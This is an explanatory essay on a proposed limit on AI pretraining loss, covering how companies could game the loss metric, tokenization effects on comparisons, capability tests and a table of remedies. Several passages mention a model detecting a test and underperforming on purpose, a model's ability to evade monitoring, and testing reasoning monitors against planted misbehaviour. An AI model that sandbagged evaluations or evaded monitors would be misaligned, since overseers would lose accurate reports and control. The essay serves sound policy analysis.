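One benefit of the reversed incentive is that it discourages contamination, which helps a company on an ordinary benchmark. A model that has already seen the test text has a lower loss on it, so a company near the limit has good reason to keep the test out of its training data.

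People disagree about how much gaming matters for this proposal. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities a company cares about. David Manheim, who wrote the post, agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be simple, but thinks the loss of a pretrained model is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Both could be right, because the alternatives are also easy to game.

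A company could also comply honestly with the limit and make things worse. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort when a rule covers only one of two tasks. An audit of the loss would not reveal a problem, because the company would have held back on pretraining as required.

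Kaplan thinks the shift could be dangerous because reinforcement learning is more likely to teach a model unintended behavior. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a good reason to worry about a limit's side effects, but not strong evidence of how large they would be. oaoage reports that Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

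### Scores from different companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, but nobody can use them to tell which company is ahead, because each measured loss on its own code and some code is much easier to predict. A model might have a loss of 0.5 on a repetitive settings file and 1.2 on an unusual algorithm. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, and even those depend on what each company put in its test.

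Token size also affects the loss. Suppose two companies' models are equally good at predicting a passage, and each model's negative logarithms add up to 1,170. If the first company's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model's loss is 0.90. If the second company's software divides it into 1,950 smaller tokens, its model's loss is 0.60.

Manheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they should. OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens per word wasn't difficult. They seem to be right about the adjustment, because a tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made a similar correction to compare his 19 models. The same issue may affect comparisons among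 OpenAI's own models, because GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

Using different test texts is a bigger obstacle, and no formula can remove it. The companies would need to run their models on the same text.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

Kaplan wants developers to track three other things: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports sharing loss data and giving outside evaluators access to models inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

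| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests on the finished model | The blind spot for later training | Companies may understate the results |
| Regular comparison of loss with capability | Decay of a fixed limit | Past rates may not hold under a limit |
| Outside auditors with access to code and data | Gaming of the loss | Some changes have both innocent and strategic reasons |
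| A shared test set, scored per character | Comparisons between companies | Later training still doesn't affect the score |

Capability tests are the most important addition, because they would have separated o1 from GPT-4o. Capability should have its own limit instead of being averaged with loss, because an average could hide a dangerous score, as it could hide a refinery's bad maintenance. With limits of 0.89 for loss and 145 for capability, GPT-4.5 would cross the loss limit and o3 would cross the capability limit.

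But Kaplan's argument about gaming also applies to capability tests. A company near the limit could give its model too little time, poor tools or badly written instructions, then report a low score. The model might also detect the test and perform below its ability. Outside evaluators can reduce gaming by the company if they run the tests themselves and have enough time and skill to draw out the model's full ability, but they can do less about a model that underperforms when it detects a test.

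Capability tests also work less well on the strongest models, which are the ones a limit is supposed to control. Kinniment and colleagues found that these abilities are getting harder to measure. An evaluator who can only say that a model scores "at least" 160 knows its minimum score but not its maximum, which is the same weakness that Kaplan finds in loss. Tests of a finished model also come too late to prevent its training. For that reason alone, loss is worth keeping as an early warning during pretraining.

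The shared test set would work best if the companies couldn't see it. If they knew the text, they could choose what to leave out of pretraining, but otherwise they would have to make their models worse at predicting text in general. Secrecy wouldn't stop the trick with a common token, though, since that token will appear in almost any test. It would also make the test harder to run, because the companies probably won't hand over their most valuable models and the evaluators can't hand over the test. One side would have to trust the other, or both would have to trust a secure computer that neither controls.

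Outside evaluators help with all of this only if they can publish unfavourable results. Pachocki doesn't say who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit, and Larsen and colleagues support his proposal only if a reasonable third party decides.

The proposal also has problems that better measurement wouldn't solve. While a limit is in force, researchers can keep finding better ways to train models and save them for later. If the limit ended or a company broke it, they could use several years of improvements at once. Someone could also steal the improvements for a developer that had never agreed to the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict some of this research too, whereas Stein-Perlman would prefer to limit computing power. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because almost every way of slowing AI development lets some unused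 progress build up, and the delay is valuable in itself.

The milestone for lifting a limit also needs a metric. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but someone would have to decide how reliable the successor must be and how to test it. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. If evaluators planted 300 examples of misbehaviour and a new monitor caught them all, by the rule of three it could still miss up to 1% of similar cases. A more capable model might also misbehave in ways unlike the planted examples.
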